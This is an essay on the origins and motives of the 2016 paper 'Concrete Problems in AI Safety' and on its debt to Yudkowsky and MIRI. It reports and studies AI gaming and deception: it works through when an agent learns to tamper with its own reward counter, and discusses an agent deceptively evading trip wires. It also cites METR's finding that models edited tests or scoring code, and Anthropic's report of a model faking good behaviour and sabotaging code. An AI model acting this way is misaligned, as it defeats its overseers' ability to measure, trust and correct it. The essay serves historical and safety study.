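Olah made the same complaint in Google's announcement of 22 June. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and thought it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. But he also described the five problems as long-term research questions, minor in 2016 but important for future systems. He was fairly open with Google's readers that the cleaning robot stood for those future systems.

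Christiano and Brockman wrote OpenAI's announcement, which came out a day earlier and doesn't mention speculation. They instead addressed many machine learning researchers who, they wrote, had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They replied that the problems were very practical, and that some were already finding their way into OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Christiano had moved away from MIRI's approach because he doubted its priorities, not because he had stopped thinking about very capable AI, so he had less reason than Olah to complain about speculation. But the post was short, so its omissions don't prove much.

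Amodei gave a more ordinary reason in an August interview with Seth Baum (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had looked for earlier research on the faults that worried him and found a fair amount, but papers on one kind of fault had little to do with papers on another, and many were about a single application. Much of the work also predated the previous three or four years of advances in neural networks. He saw a "middle space" between this literature and the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for general lessons about systems that people were building or would soon build. By his account, the paper is about machine learning partly because somebody needed to review the machine learning literature.

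He also disliked the word "superintelligence". He told Wiblin in 2017 that he preferred to talk about artificial general intelligence, because nobody knows whether a machine would quickly go far beyond human level. "Superintelligence" implies that it would, and none of the five problems depends on whether it does.

### Four motives

The authors had at least four motives, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. They state two in the paper and hint at a third. The evidence for the fourth comes from what they said elsewhere.

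The motive Amodei and colleagues state most directly is precision. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI does what its designers asked in a way they never wanted. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, gives the example of an AI that is supposed to solve world hunger and kills people when they become hungry. Something has clearly gone wrong, but we can't tell from the example whether the designer wrote down the wrong objective, checked the results too rarely or trained the system on misleading data. Amodei and colleagues put these problems into separate categories because each needs a different remedy, whereas a horror story about superintelligence can easily combine all three.

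They also said they wanted to describe problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Amodei explained why in the August interview with Conn. A researcher suspects a fault, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. He thought science in general had benefited a lot from this loop, and he called his disagreement with people who study extreme scenarios "more tactical". A year later he told Wiblin that nobody can really do research on general AI before anyone can build it. He said the usual technique for studying a future topic is to find a "short term bridge", something conceptually similar that a researcher can test now.

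In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was looking into the risk from superintelligence, published a summary of Amodei's views, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. According to Kaufman (2017), Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even if nobody cared about the long term. In Kaufman's account, Amodei also thought researchers would find out sooner when they were fooling themselves if their work had to produce systems that could do something new.

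"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only partly states the belief that weak and strong systems share the same faults. Amodei and colleagues expected the "fundamental challenges" they described to become more important as AI improved, which makes sense only if stronger systems have the same faults. Amodei was more explicit in conversation. In August 2016 he said that if an AI more powerful than people had the problems in the paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios" that Bostrom describes. He told Wiblin that he deliberately thought about what could go wrong with a system rather than how powerful it was. An agent playing a video game, a robot cleaning a house and a general AI could all have the wrong objective function.

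One of his examples was distributional shift. The Google Photos mistake was the short-term version. In the long-term version, an AI trained in a simulation accidentally breaks a lot of things when it starts working in the real world. In the most extreme case, he imagined a superintelligence building its first Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell around a star that collects its energy.

The authors don't say in the paper that they were trying to win over sceptical researchers. The best evidence of this motive from 2016 is the doubt that Christiano and Brockman set out to answer. Amodei confirmed the motive in 2017, when he told Wiblin that machine learning researchers had largely thought AI safety was about machines that would malevolently rise up and attack their creators. Those who knew better, he said, still worried that talk of safety would feed such fears. He thought this situation was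 silly, and that safety researchers shouldn't make every other word "AGI". Olah later described the paper as almost a political project, which also suggests this motive.

The persuasion seems to have worked. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had spoken out against long-term worries about AI, said of the authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions," and Amodei quoted this to Conn's listeners. A LessWrong commenter liked that the robot's failures were nothing like the *Terminator* films, because this might make people take them more seriously. But the good reception doesn't show that the authors planned it, and Amodei said the response was more positive than he had expected.

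The wish to persuade sceptics probably explains the paper's tone and its use of a cleaning robot better than it explains the choice of the five problems. If that had been the only aim, the authors could have kept to everyday examples such as accents and wet mops, but they also included one of the stranger topics in the literature on AI risk.

### Wireheading

Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. People who wrote about AI risk saw that a machine might do something similar. If its goal is to get as much reward as possible, it has no reason to earn the reward as its designers intended once it can control the reward mechanism. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that such a machine could go on to use up the resources of the universe to protect and extend its reward, rather than remain passive.

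Amodei and colleagues point out that although reinforcement learning theory treats reward as coming from the environment, in a real machine a physical object, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute it, even if the reward is only the score in a board game. An agent that can act widely enough could tamper with that object. For example, a program that plays a board game could alter the sensor that counts the score. They list this problem under reward hacking as "environmental embedding" and mention that people often call it wireheading.

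A little arithmetic shows how ordinary the reasoning is. Suppose the program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins 60 per cent of its games by playing properly. Its expected reward is 0.6. Suppose it can also forget about the game and try to alter the counter. This succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise it loses. Tampering pays if

$$q > 0.6.$$

A program learns to leave the counter alone if tampering would succeed 5 or 55 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, it learns under the same training to tamper in every game. Its objective is the same in all three cases, and tampering doesn't require malice, self-awareness or a wish to be free.

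The new wording keeps the same mechanism and more of the danger than a reader might expect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". Its authors thought wireheading would be especially hard to prevent, and that an agent that had found an easy source of reward wouldn't be inclined to stop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out the rest of Bostrom's story, namely how the agent becomes powerful, how quickly this happens, and what it does to the world after it has taken control of its reward. This is a loss, because somebody who has read only about the board game could reasonably conclude that the worst an agent can do is ruin the game.

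Writing about machine learning failures gives the authors problems they can test. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own observations, and ordinary reinforcement learning agents use it to give themselves high rewards. Amodei and colleagues wanted environments in which agents could do this without being handed such a device. In a detailed enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might bend the light around it so that it sees whatever earns the highest reward. A researcher could try remedies and count how often each one fails.

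One remedy they suggest is to reward the agent for the future it plans, judged by its current reward function. Once the program has altered the counter, nobody can use the reward to discourage it, but the designer can still penalise the plan. If the designer deducts 1 point for planning to tamper, tampering is worth −1 however good the program gets at it, and playing properly is still worth 0.6. They compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. The remedy depends on recognising a plan to tamper, which may be easy when the reward comes from a counter and much harder when it comes from a person.

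### The long-term worry in the text

The authors return to the long term in their conclusion, where they call small accidents "a very concrete threat" and say the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge. They still think it worthwhile and prudent to develop an approach to safety that will remain relevant as autonomous systems become more powerful. Earlier, they contrast their empirical work with the work of the "futurist community", which includes MIRI and Bostrom's institute, but they expect their own approach to help with many possible risks, "both short- and long-term".

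Other traces are easier to miss. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that overloads a power grid because it is confidently wrong about where people need electricity. They say that making sure an agent lets people shut it down is an interesting problem in its own right. They also suggest trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and which alert its operators if it tries. One sentence in this list of engineering suggestions describes an AI deceiving its operators: a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire, leave it alone, and do harm in less obvious ways.

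People close to the authors saw the paper as relevant to long-term safety. Krakovna (2016), who had given the authors detailed feedback, wrote in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky recommended the paper the same week to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable it was to reduce potential risks from advanced AI. He also disclosed, without naming them, that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy similarly argued that people could already do technical work that might later reduce "accident risks".

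In 2015, Steinhardt argued for ordinary safety engineering and, more tentatively, for extra precautions. *Concrete Problems* argues at length for ordinary safety engineering and covers the extra precautions in a few sentences.

Amodei spoke more freely about the long term in 2017. He told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9 per cent safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999 per cent safe, a hundredfold reduction in failures. A general AI would work in a far wider range of situations than a car, and if it were running the stock market or the economy, a mistake could take a long time to undo. He thought there might be a better than even chance that safety would turn out to be manageable. Even then, he wouldn't call the risk overblown, just as he wouldn't regret installing a fire alarm if the smoke came from a barbecue.

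According to Kaufman, Amodei also thought the way researchers divided their time could create danger. He thought an intelligent system has to predict, act and pursue complex goals, and that researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action. This had worked for tasks with simple goals, such as winning at Go. But the sooner general AI arrived, the less experience people would have in specifying complicated goals, and the greater the risk that they would get them wrong. This is a long-term worry, but it leads directly to research on reward functions.

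### Will stronger systems fail in the same way?

One objection is that we may learn little about the faults of a system smarter than its designers by studying those of an office robot. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, made this case in a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He warned against assuming that safety work for present systems will also do for later ones because "it's all just AI". Rockets and aeroplanes both depend on materials and aerodynamics, he argued, but rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash because they are under much greater stress and a small defect is more likely to destroy them. He thought AI would come under a new kind of stress when a system began to take into account that people might interfere with it, that they act on their beliefs, and that it could change those beliefs.

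Soares's comparison with a space probe is a stronger objection to Amodei's method. Engineers can send a probe new software only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work, so those parts have to work the first time. Amodei's feedback loop only works if researchers can survive, notice and correct failures, and Soares was worried about a failure that would leave them unable to correct anything.

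The board game shows how tests could mislead researchers. While the program's chance of successfully altering the counter rises from 5 to 55 per cent, they will see no tampering. They might conclude that it has learned to play fair, but a slightly more skilful version will tamper every time. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's work on machine learning, described a similar tipping point in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In her example, a robot makes sandwiches and a person rates them with a reward button. If the robot becomes capable enough, its best action is to take the button and press it itself.

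In May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems*, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team, Taylor and two colleagues, would spend at least a year on what to do if machine learning techniques like those of the day led to general AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), published that July, MIRI's older agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, since those would probably need the most work and might change how researchers saw everything else. Amodei and his co-authors started with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, since those were the easiest to connect with existing research. MIRI placed its machine learning agenda between the two. By this description, both sides were working on long-term problems and disagreed about where to begin.

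The two papers also differ on what counts as a solution. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted solutions that would work for systems far more capable than any that existed. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing something it could find out, or not thinking of some strategy. Several suggestions in *Concrete Problems* fail this test, including trip wires and training an agent so that it can't understand how its reward is produced. Penalising an agent for planning to tamper with its reward does better, since it doesn't require the agent to be ignorant.

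### A sandwich and a delusion box

MIRI's own treatment of wireheading gives a good idea of the difference. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that should put a sandwich in a room and observes the room through a camera and a scale. They want its goal to be about the sandwich and not about the readings. So a person first puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records this as the goal state $G$. It then scores any other state $S$ by how closely it resembles $G$:

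$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2.$$

$\phi$ turns a complicated state into a short list of numbers. The system chooses these numbers to predict what it would observe next, whatever it did. For simplicity, let $\phi$ be a single number, with $\phi(G) = 0$.

| State | $\phi$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A real sandwich | 0 | 0 |
| A photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale | 4 | −16 |
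| A virtual world that imitates a room with a sandwich | 0 | 0 |

The photograph scores badly because the system would discover the trick if it moved the camera. But the virtual world is a delusion box, where nothing the system does will reveal that the sandwich is missing. $\phi$ is therefore the same as for a real sandwich, so the goal doesn't distinguish between the two.

Their tentative answer is to stop $\phi$ from changing quickly. Just before the system plugs itself in, it could still look around and see an empty room, so suppose $\phi$ is 4 at that moment. If $\phi$ can change by at most 1 per step, it is still at least 3 after the system enters the virtual world. The score is then at most −9, so entering no longer looks as good as making a sandwich. However, the limit applies to each step separately, so $\phi$ could drift back to 0 after four steps inside. Taylor and colleagues thought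 the approach was worth exploring but needed more theoretical and empirical work.

Amodei and his co-authors would have put an agent in a room with a delusion box and watched what it did. MIRI was trying to define a goal that would give an agent no reason to use the box, even if the agent understood the box perfectly. If the definition worked, it would be more useful than the experiment. But an experiment can show that an idea has failed, and in 2016 no agent was capable enough to test the definition on.

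### What the authors could reply

Amodei conceded much of the objection, telling Wiblin that some problems were almost certainly specific to very powerful systems and that the five in the paper wouldn't cover everything. But he was much less confident that anyone could identify the others in advance. He preferred to work on the problems people could already identify, update the techniques as systems improved, and leave whatever remained for late in the process or for somebody with better foresight.

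He also accepted the risk that future systems might be so different that none of this work would matter. If useful safety research wasn't possible yet, he would have spent his time on some other direction in machine learning, and if it was, he would have given it a head start. This is a good answer to the charge of wasted effort, but it doesn't answer Soares's point about the space probe, because work left until late in the process may not be done in time if the system has to be right the first time.

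The authors had a better reply, implicit in the experiments they proposed. Researchers can leave the counter exposed instead of waiting for an agent skilful enough to break into a well-protected one. A poor player that wins 20 per cent of its games will tamper as soon as it has more than a 20 per cent chance of success, so a weak agent can show the incentive years before a strong one could break into a protected counter. But this doesn't reproduce the case that most worried MIRI, an agent that knows it is being watched.

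Weak systems were already providing examples of reward hacking. A few months after the paper, Amodei was working with a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. An older case appears in both *Concrete Problems* and Soares's talk. Two researchers had used a simple evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal, and to their surprise it came up with a radio that picked up a nearby computer's signal. The two sides agreed that reward hacking doesn't require much intelligence, but disagreed about how much else changes in highly intelligent systems.

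By 2025, researchers could observe reward hacking in far more capable systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that June that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, had changed the tests or scoring code that measured their work. This was almost exactly what the board-game program had done with its counter, so the authors were right that the fault would carry over. But when METR's researchers asked o3 whether the user intended such behaviour, it said no. MIRI had long argued that a system could understand what people wanted and still pursue something else.

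In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, then began to fake good behaviour and sabotage code, which nobody had trained it to do. A reader of the five problems wouldn't expect this, and it supports the objection that stronger systems fail in new ways. But the researchers found by experiment that the cheating led to the other behaviour, and that they could largely break the link by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This is how Amodei had hoped the feedback loop would work. It worked because the researchers caught the model and could retrain it, so it doesn't show what would happen with a system that has to be right the first time.

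## How much did the authors owe to Yudkowsky and MIRI?

Yudkowsky and MIRI probably inspired a good part of Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei's worry about powerful AI, or at least sharpened it through long arguments. They had less influence on the five problems themselves, because most of these have older sources in machine learning, statistics and economics. There is no record of direct contact between MIRI and Olah, Schulman or Mané before the paper.

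People disagree about how much the authors owed to Yudkowsky and MIRI partly because they are answering different questions. Someone can learn to worry about AI from Yudkowsky and still find every example in machine learning journals. It therefore helps to ask separately whether an author learned to worry about AI from MIRI, whether the author had another source for that worry, and whether the paper would have listed the same problems without MIRI.

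### The case for a large debt

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They think *Concrete Problems* "operationalized" the two men's concerns by turning them into a technical programme. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip story, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

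These are a few sentences of background in a study of co-authorship among researchers, and Roytburg and Miller offer no evidence that the authors started from these stories. They also find no counterpart for safe exploration or distributional shift. The paperclip story fits side effects well, since the AI in it is indifferent to everything its goal leaves out. Deception fits reward hacking less well, because a robot that shuts off its own camera may not be trying to fool anyone.

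Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), which Amodei and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. In it, he distinguishes between building the wrong thing and building something that doesn't work the way its makers think. He illustrates the second mistake by retelling a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

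The tank story in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is an example of distributional shift, and his distinction between kinds of failure resembles the paper's division between wrong objectives and failures of learning. But software engineers had long distinguished between building the right thing and building it right, and critics of neural networks were telling the tank story by the early 1990s, though the incident may never have happened. So the chapter is at least as good evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed from computer scientists as that the authors borrowed from him.

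Few people have given Yudkowsky as much credit as Sam Altman, though not for influencing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reported. Altman said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. A news report reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky, who has described crying alone at night after OpenAI's creation.

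Altman didn't mention *Concrete Problems*. If he was right about OpenAI, Yudkowsky helped bring about the laboratory that employed Schulman and paid for some of Christiano's work. That is a real debt, but it has little to do with what the authors wrote. Schulman traced his interest in general AI to Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have claimed the paper as his own. Scott Alexander reported on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Yudkowsky thought mainstream AI safety had absorbed his criticisms only superficially. He compared its researchers to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to an objection by adding a few more pulleys. If he felt the same about *Concrete Problems*, he is unlikely to have called it a restatement of his ideas.

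### What the bibliography shows

Amodei and colleagues list 170 works. Yudkowsky wrote one of them, and five more appear as examples of MIRI's research. The authors cite Yudkowsky's chapter twice, each time alongside Bostrom's book and only to warn about the long term. They cite the five MIRI papers once, in a paragraph near the end about the "futurist community".

Two of the five papers are by Scott Garrabrant and others, on how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. Critch wrote one about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, which extends work that Christiano had done with Yudkowsky. Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote one about decision theory. Only the fifth, by Taylor, comes close to any of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Taylor proposed an AI that doesn't always choose the plan with the highest score. Given 1,000 ordinary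 plans, for example, it might pick one at random from the best 100. The plan with the highest score is often the one that exploits a mistake in the scoring, so this is a possible remedy for reward hacking, but Amodei and colleagues don't mention it in their discussion of that problem.

The oldest of the five papers dates from July 2015. By then Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei had all known Yudkowsky for well over a year, so they can't have got the worry from any of these papers. The authors more likely cited them to tell readers what MIRI was working on at the time.

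"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits MIRI with having studied some of the same issues, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and names wireheading, environmental embedding and counterfactual reasoning. Its own discussion of counterfactuals, though, cites statisticians, starting with a 1923 paper by Jerzy Neyman on agricultural experiments. Neyman wanted to know what a plot of land would have yielded with a different treatment, while MIRI wanted to know how an agent should think about actions it isn't going to take. The two questions are related, but Neyman's is much more useful for getting a speech recogniser to work in a noisy café.

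The bibliography may also understate the debt. Amodei and colleagues call it an interesting problem to make an agent that lets people shut it down, and they cite work from Berkeley and a paper by Orseau and Armstrong. They leave out "Corrigibility" (2015), by Soares, Yudkowsky and two others, which is about this problem. One of their suggestions against reward hacking, "variable indifference", sounds a lot like Armstrong's "Utility indifference" (2010), but they cite his report only at the end. They give no source for another suggestion, the trip wire, which is one of the control methods in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They may have thought these ideas too familiar to need a citation, or worried that citing them would put sceptics off.

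### Where the five problems came from

The authors gave the other main account, that the paper grew out of machine learning. In the interview with Conn, Amodei traced his interest in AI safety to brittle speech and image recognisers, and added that all the authors had found they shared "the same general perspective". The sources of the five problems largely support his account.

Amodei and colleagues cite nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute in their discussions of safe exploration and distributional shift. They call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, and they cite two surveys of it along with work on helicopters and Mars rovers. For distributional shift, they rely on statisticians' methods for reweighting data and on techniques that economists had been developing since 1949.

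Reward hacking has a more mixed history. Part of the idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Suppose a cleaning robot normally uses a litre of bleach for every ten rooms, so its designer gives it ten points per litre. Cleaning 40 rooms earns 40 points, while pouring 20 litres down the drain earns 200. The authors also describe an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which gets them more clicks and makes them look even more popular. People could discover these faults without MIRI's work. Earlier writing on wireheading, however, was mostly about agents far more capable than any that existed.

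On side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Armstrong's "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", a 2012 LessWrong post about how to make an AI achieve its goal while changing little else. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so this debt is more to LessWrong than to MIRI. In a footnote, the paper compares avoiding side effects to a problem John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, which is how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything in the world.

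An even closer precedent is a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni called on AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm people. One of their examples is a program that frees up disk space by deleting files its owner can't replace. This is essentially the same problem as the robot and the vase, and they described it six years before MIRI was founded. Amodei and colleagues mention the paper only in a list of earlier calls for work on safety. Etzioni is also the sceptic who later praised them.

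Scalable oversight owes most to Christiano's essays, but the methods the authors propose came from machine learning. In one, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton had described in 1993, a manager agent sets tasks for lower-level agents and rewards them for finishing. The authors point out in a footnote that these lower-level agents might not serve the manager's real goals, just as the manager might not serve its owner's. Somebody worried about controlling powerful AI would naturally notice this problem, but it arises even in an ordinary learning method.

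| Problem | Older technical sources | Sources connected with the long-term worry |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | McCarthy and Hayes, Weld and Etzioni | Armstrong's LessWrong post |
| Reward hacking | Goodhart's law, advertising systems | Work on wireheading |
| Scalable oversight | Learning rewards from people, manager agents | Christiano's essays |
| Safe exploration | A large literature on reinforcement learning | None cited |
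| Distributional shift | Statistics and econometrics | None cited |

### Karnofsky, Bostrom and the grants

The ideas may also have reached the authors through other people. In a comment on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), a former MIRI researcher, apparently Jessica Taylor, described effective altruists as people who significantly disagreed with MIRI "while still doing a bunch of interpretive labor", meaning that they worked to understand what MIRI meant. This describes Karnofsky well, and Amodei and Steinhardt to some extent.

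Scholars often give effective altruism a large part in the history of AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk studies and longtermism "foundational" to the field. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. They examine how web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. Much of their evidence concerns a field that had grown enormously since 2016, so it can't settle where the six "Concrete Problems" authors got their ideas before then.

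Amodei most likely learned about MIRI through GiveWell, which he had followed since 2008. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell spoke with MIRI's staff in February 2011 and had conversations that year with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major MIRI donor. GiveWell's staff continued the discussion partly because its readers were so interested in the subject. Karnofsky published a post about MIRI's work in 2012. By October 2013 he, Amodei and Steinhardt knew MIRI well enough to have a list of complaints. Amodei could have read LessWrong on his own, and no record shows whether he came across it or GiveWell's discussion of MIRI first.

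Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the 2015 grants came too late to introduce these ideas to Christiano, Steinhardt or Amodei, who had all worked or argued with Yudkowsky before the book appeared. But the book and the grants may well have affected when the authors wrote and who was willing to listen. Christiano also had his own connection to Bostrom. *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016), republished by the Future of Life Institute, describes him as a research associate of Bostrom's institute.

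People could also develop this worry without any direct or indirect influence from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Timelines Wiki lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that resembles Yudkowsky's arguments, and in 2016 Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly. The idea of a machine that does exactly what it is told is older still. When Amodei explained side effects to Seth Baum, Baum said it sounded like the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded.

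*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as motivated by both old worries about a technological singularity and the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. That seems about right for *Concrete Problems* too, although the balance varied a lot between authors.

### Who had a reason to say what?

In 2016 the authors had good reason to stress their technical roots, because they wanted to persuade machine learning researchers, many of whom would have stopped reading at the word "superintelligence". In Google's announcement, Olah called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, which gave readers little reason to suspect that the authors had learned from it.

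Later writers from the community often have the opposite reason. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong writer states that AI safety "emerged from the rat/EA communities" (rationalists and effective altruists) and that they made the first significant efforts to build the field. Members of a community naturally remember what their own side did. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, instead blames people who worried about AI for speeding it up, which makes sense only if they had a lot of influence.

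Statements the authors made against their own interest are more useful evidence. The paper cites a LessWrong post, which could only make sceptics more suspicious. In the August interview, Amodei himself brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky and called their work thought-provoking. So the authors knew about these ideas and took them seriously.

In its July 2016 newsletter, MIRI called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and academia, without claiming credit for it. Ngo treats the paper as an early step in a shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach, and writes that Amodei was "still new to the field". For Amodei's views, Ngo recommends a 2014 discussion with Yudkowsky, which is probably the October 2013 meeting that MIRI published in 2014.

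A commenter on *What just happened?* makes a similar admission. This commenter, whom the paper on cooperating programs credits with its main result, doubts that such mathematics has much connection with the AI systems that companies are now developing, and considers it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. If people who helped to create MIRI's mathematics think this, it probably contributed little to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

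### Author by author

The last column of the table rates the evidence for each row as a whole. There is generally better evidence about whom an author knew than about what the author learned from them.

| Author | Did the worry come from MIRI? | Another source | Same problems without MIRI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Probably in part | Concern for the very long run | Scalable oversight doubtful | Strong |
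| Steinhardt | Probably in part | Verification and statistics | Distributional shift very likely | Strong |
| Amodei | Partly, perhaps through Karnofsky | Speech recognition | Distributional shift very likely, wrong objectives unclear | Fairly strong |
| Olah | No known direct link | Friends, and the opacity of neural networks | Unclear | Weak |
| Schulman | No known direct link | Kurzweil, and meetings in 2015 | Reward hacking likely | Weak |
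| Mané | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Christiano's case is the hardest to judge, even though he wrote the most. He was on LessWrong by 2010 and then worked with Yudkowsky on logic, so MIRI clearly shaped what he worked on. But his main motive was the welfare of enormous future populations, which might have led him to AI without anyone's help. His essays on training came out of his doubts about MIRI's priorities, so he owed MIRI something even where he disagreed with it.

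Yudkowsky's influence on Steinhardt is easier to identify. Steinhardt heard from him that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values, and built an essay around the idea that the paper cites as inspiration. *Concrete Problems* uses the same idea when it states that a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Steinhardt demonstrably got this idea from Yudkowsky, though any machine learning researcher could have worked it out, since the designer supplies the objective function.

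Amodei may have changed his mind the most, but he hasn't explained what led him to take wrong objectives more seriously after 2013. It could have been Yudkowsky's argument, Steinhardt's essay, or watching reinforcement learning agents exploit bugs in video games.

The answers for Olah and Schulman depend on a few remarks in later interviews. Schulman mentioned "initial meetings about AI safety" but didn't say who attended, so somebody from MIRI may have been there. Ngo writes only that Schulman worked mainly on reinforcement learning and was sympathetic enough to safety to co-author the paper.

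### What would the list have looked like without MIRI?

In 2015 Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a long survey of safe reinforcement learning, to which Amodei and colleagues refer their readers. It is a fair example of what machine learning researchers wrote about safety when they weren't thinking about superintelligence. The survey is about how to avoid disasters while maximising a reward. It covers far less of what happens if the reward is wrong, which is the problem in both side effects and reward hacking.

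Weld and Etzioni's paper suggests that researchers would have thought of side effects without MIRI. But twenty-two years later, Amodei and colleagues still found much less prior work on side effects than on safe exploration. They thought this might be because earlier agents and their environments had been too simple for the problem to matter much. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful has a reason to work on the problem before that happens, and in the years before 2016 MIRI had done more than most to spread that expectation.

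MIRI published its own machine learning agenda a month after *Concrete Problems*, and about half of its eight problems resemble ones in the earlier paper. Taylor began a talk on the agenda with the difficulty of evaluating an AI's actions, which is close to scalable oversight. The agenda also covers side effects, goals that concern the world and not just a sensor's readings, and cases that the training data leave ambiguous. It has no counterpart to safe exploration.

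The two groups were in contact, so this overlap is only weak evidence that anyone who thought carefully about the subject would arrive at much the same list. Taylor had discussed *Concrete Problems* with its authors. MIRI was also following Christiano closely, and its June 2016 newsletter listed four of his new posts, including one on the difficulty of designing rewards. By then, Christiano and MIRI were influencing each other.

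Without MIRI, a paper on accidents in machine learning would very probably still have covered safe exploration, distributional shift and the more ordinary kinds of reward hacking. The topics most likely to be missing are scalable oversight and wireheading, because both came largely from people thinking about AI more capable than its overseers. It is harder to say whether anyone would have put the remaining problems in one paper. García and Fernández had not done so, whereas Amodei did after arguing with Yudkowsky since 2013.
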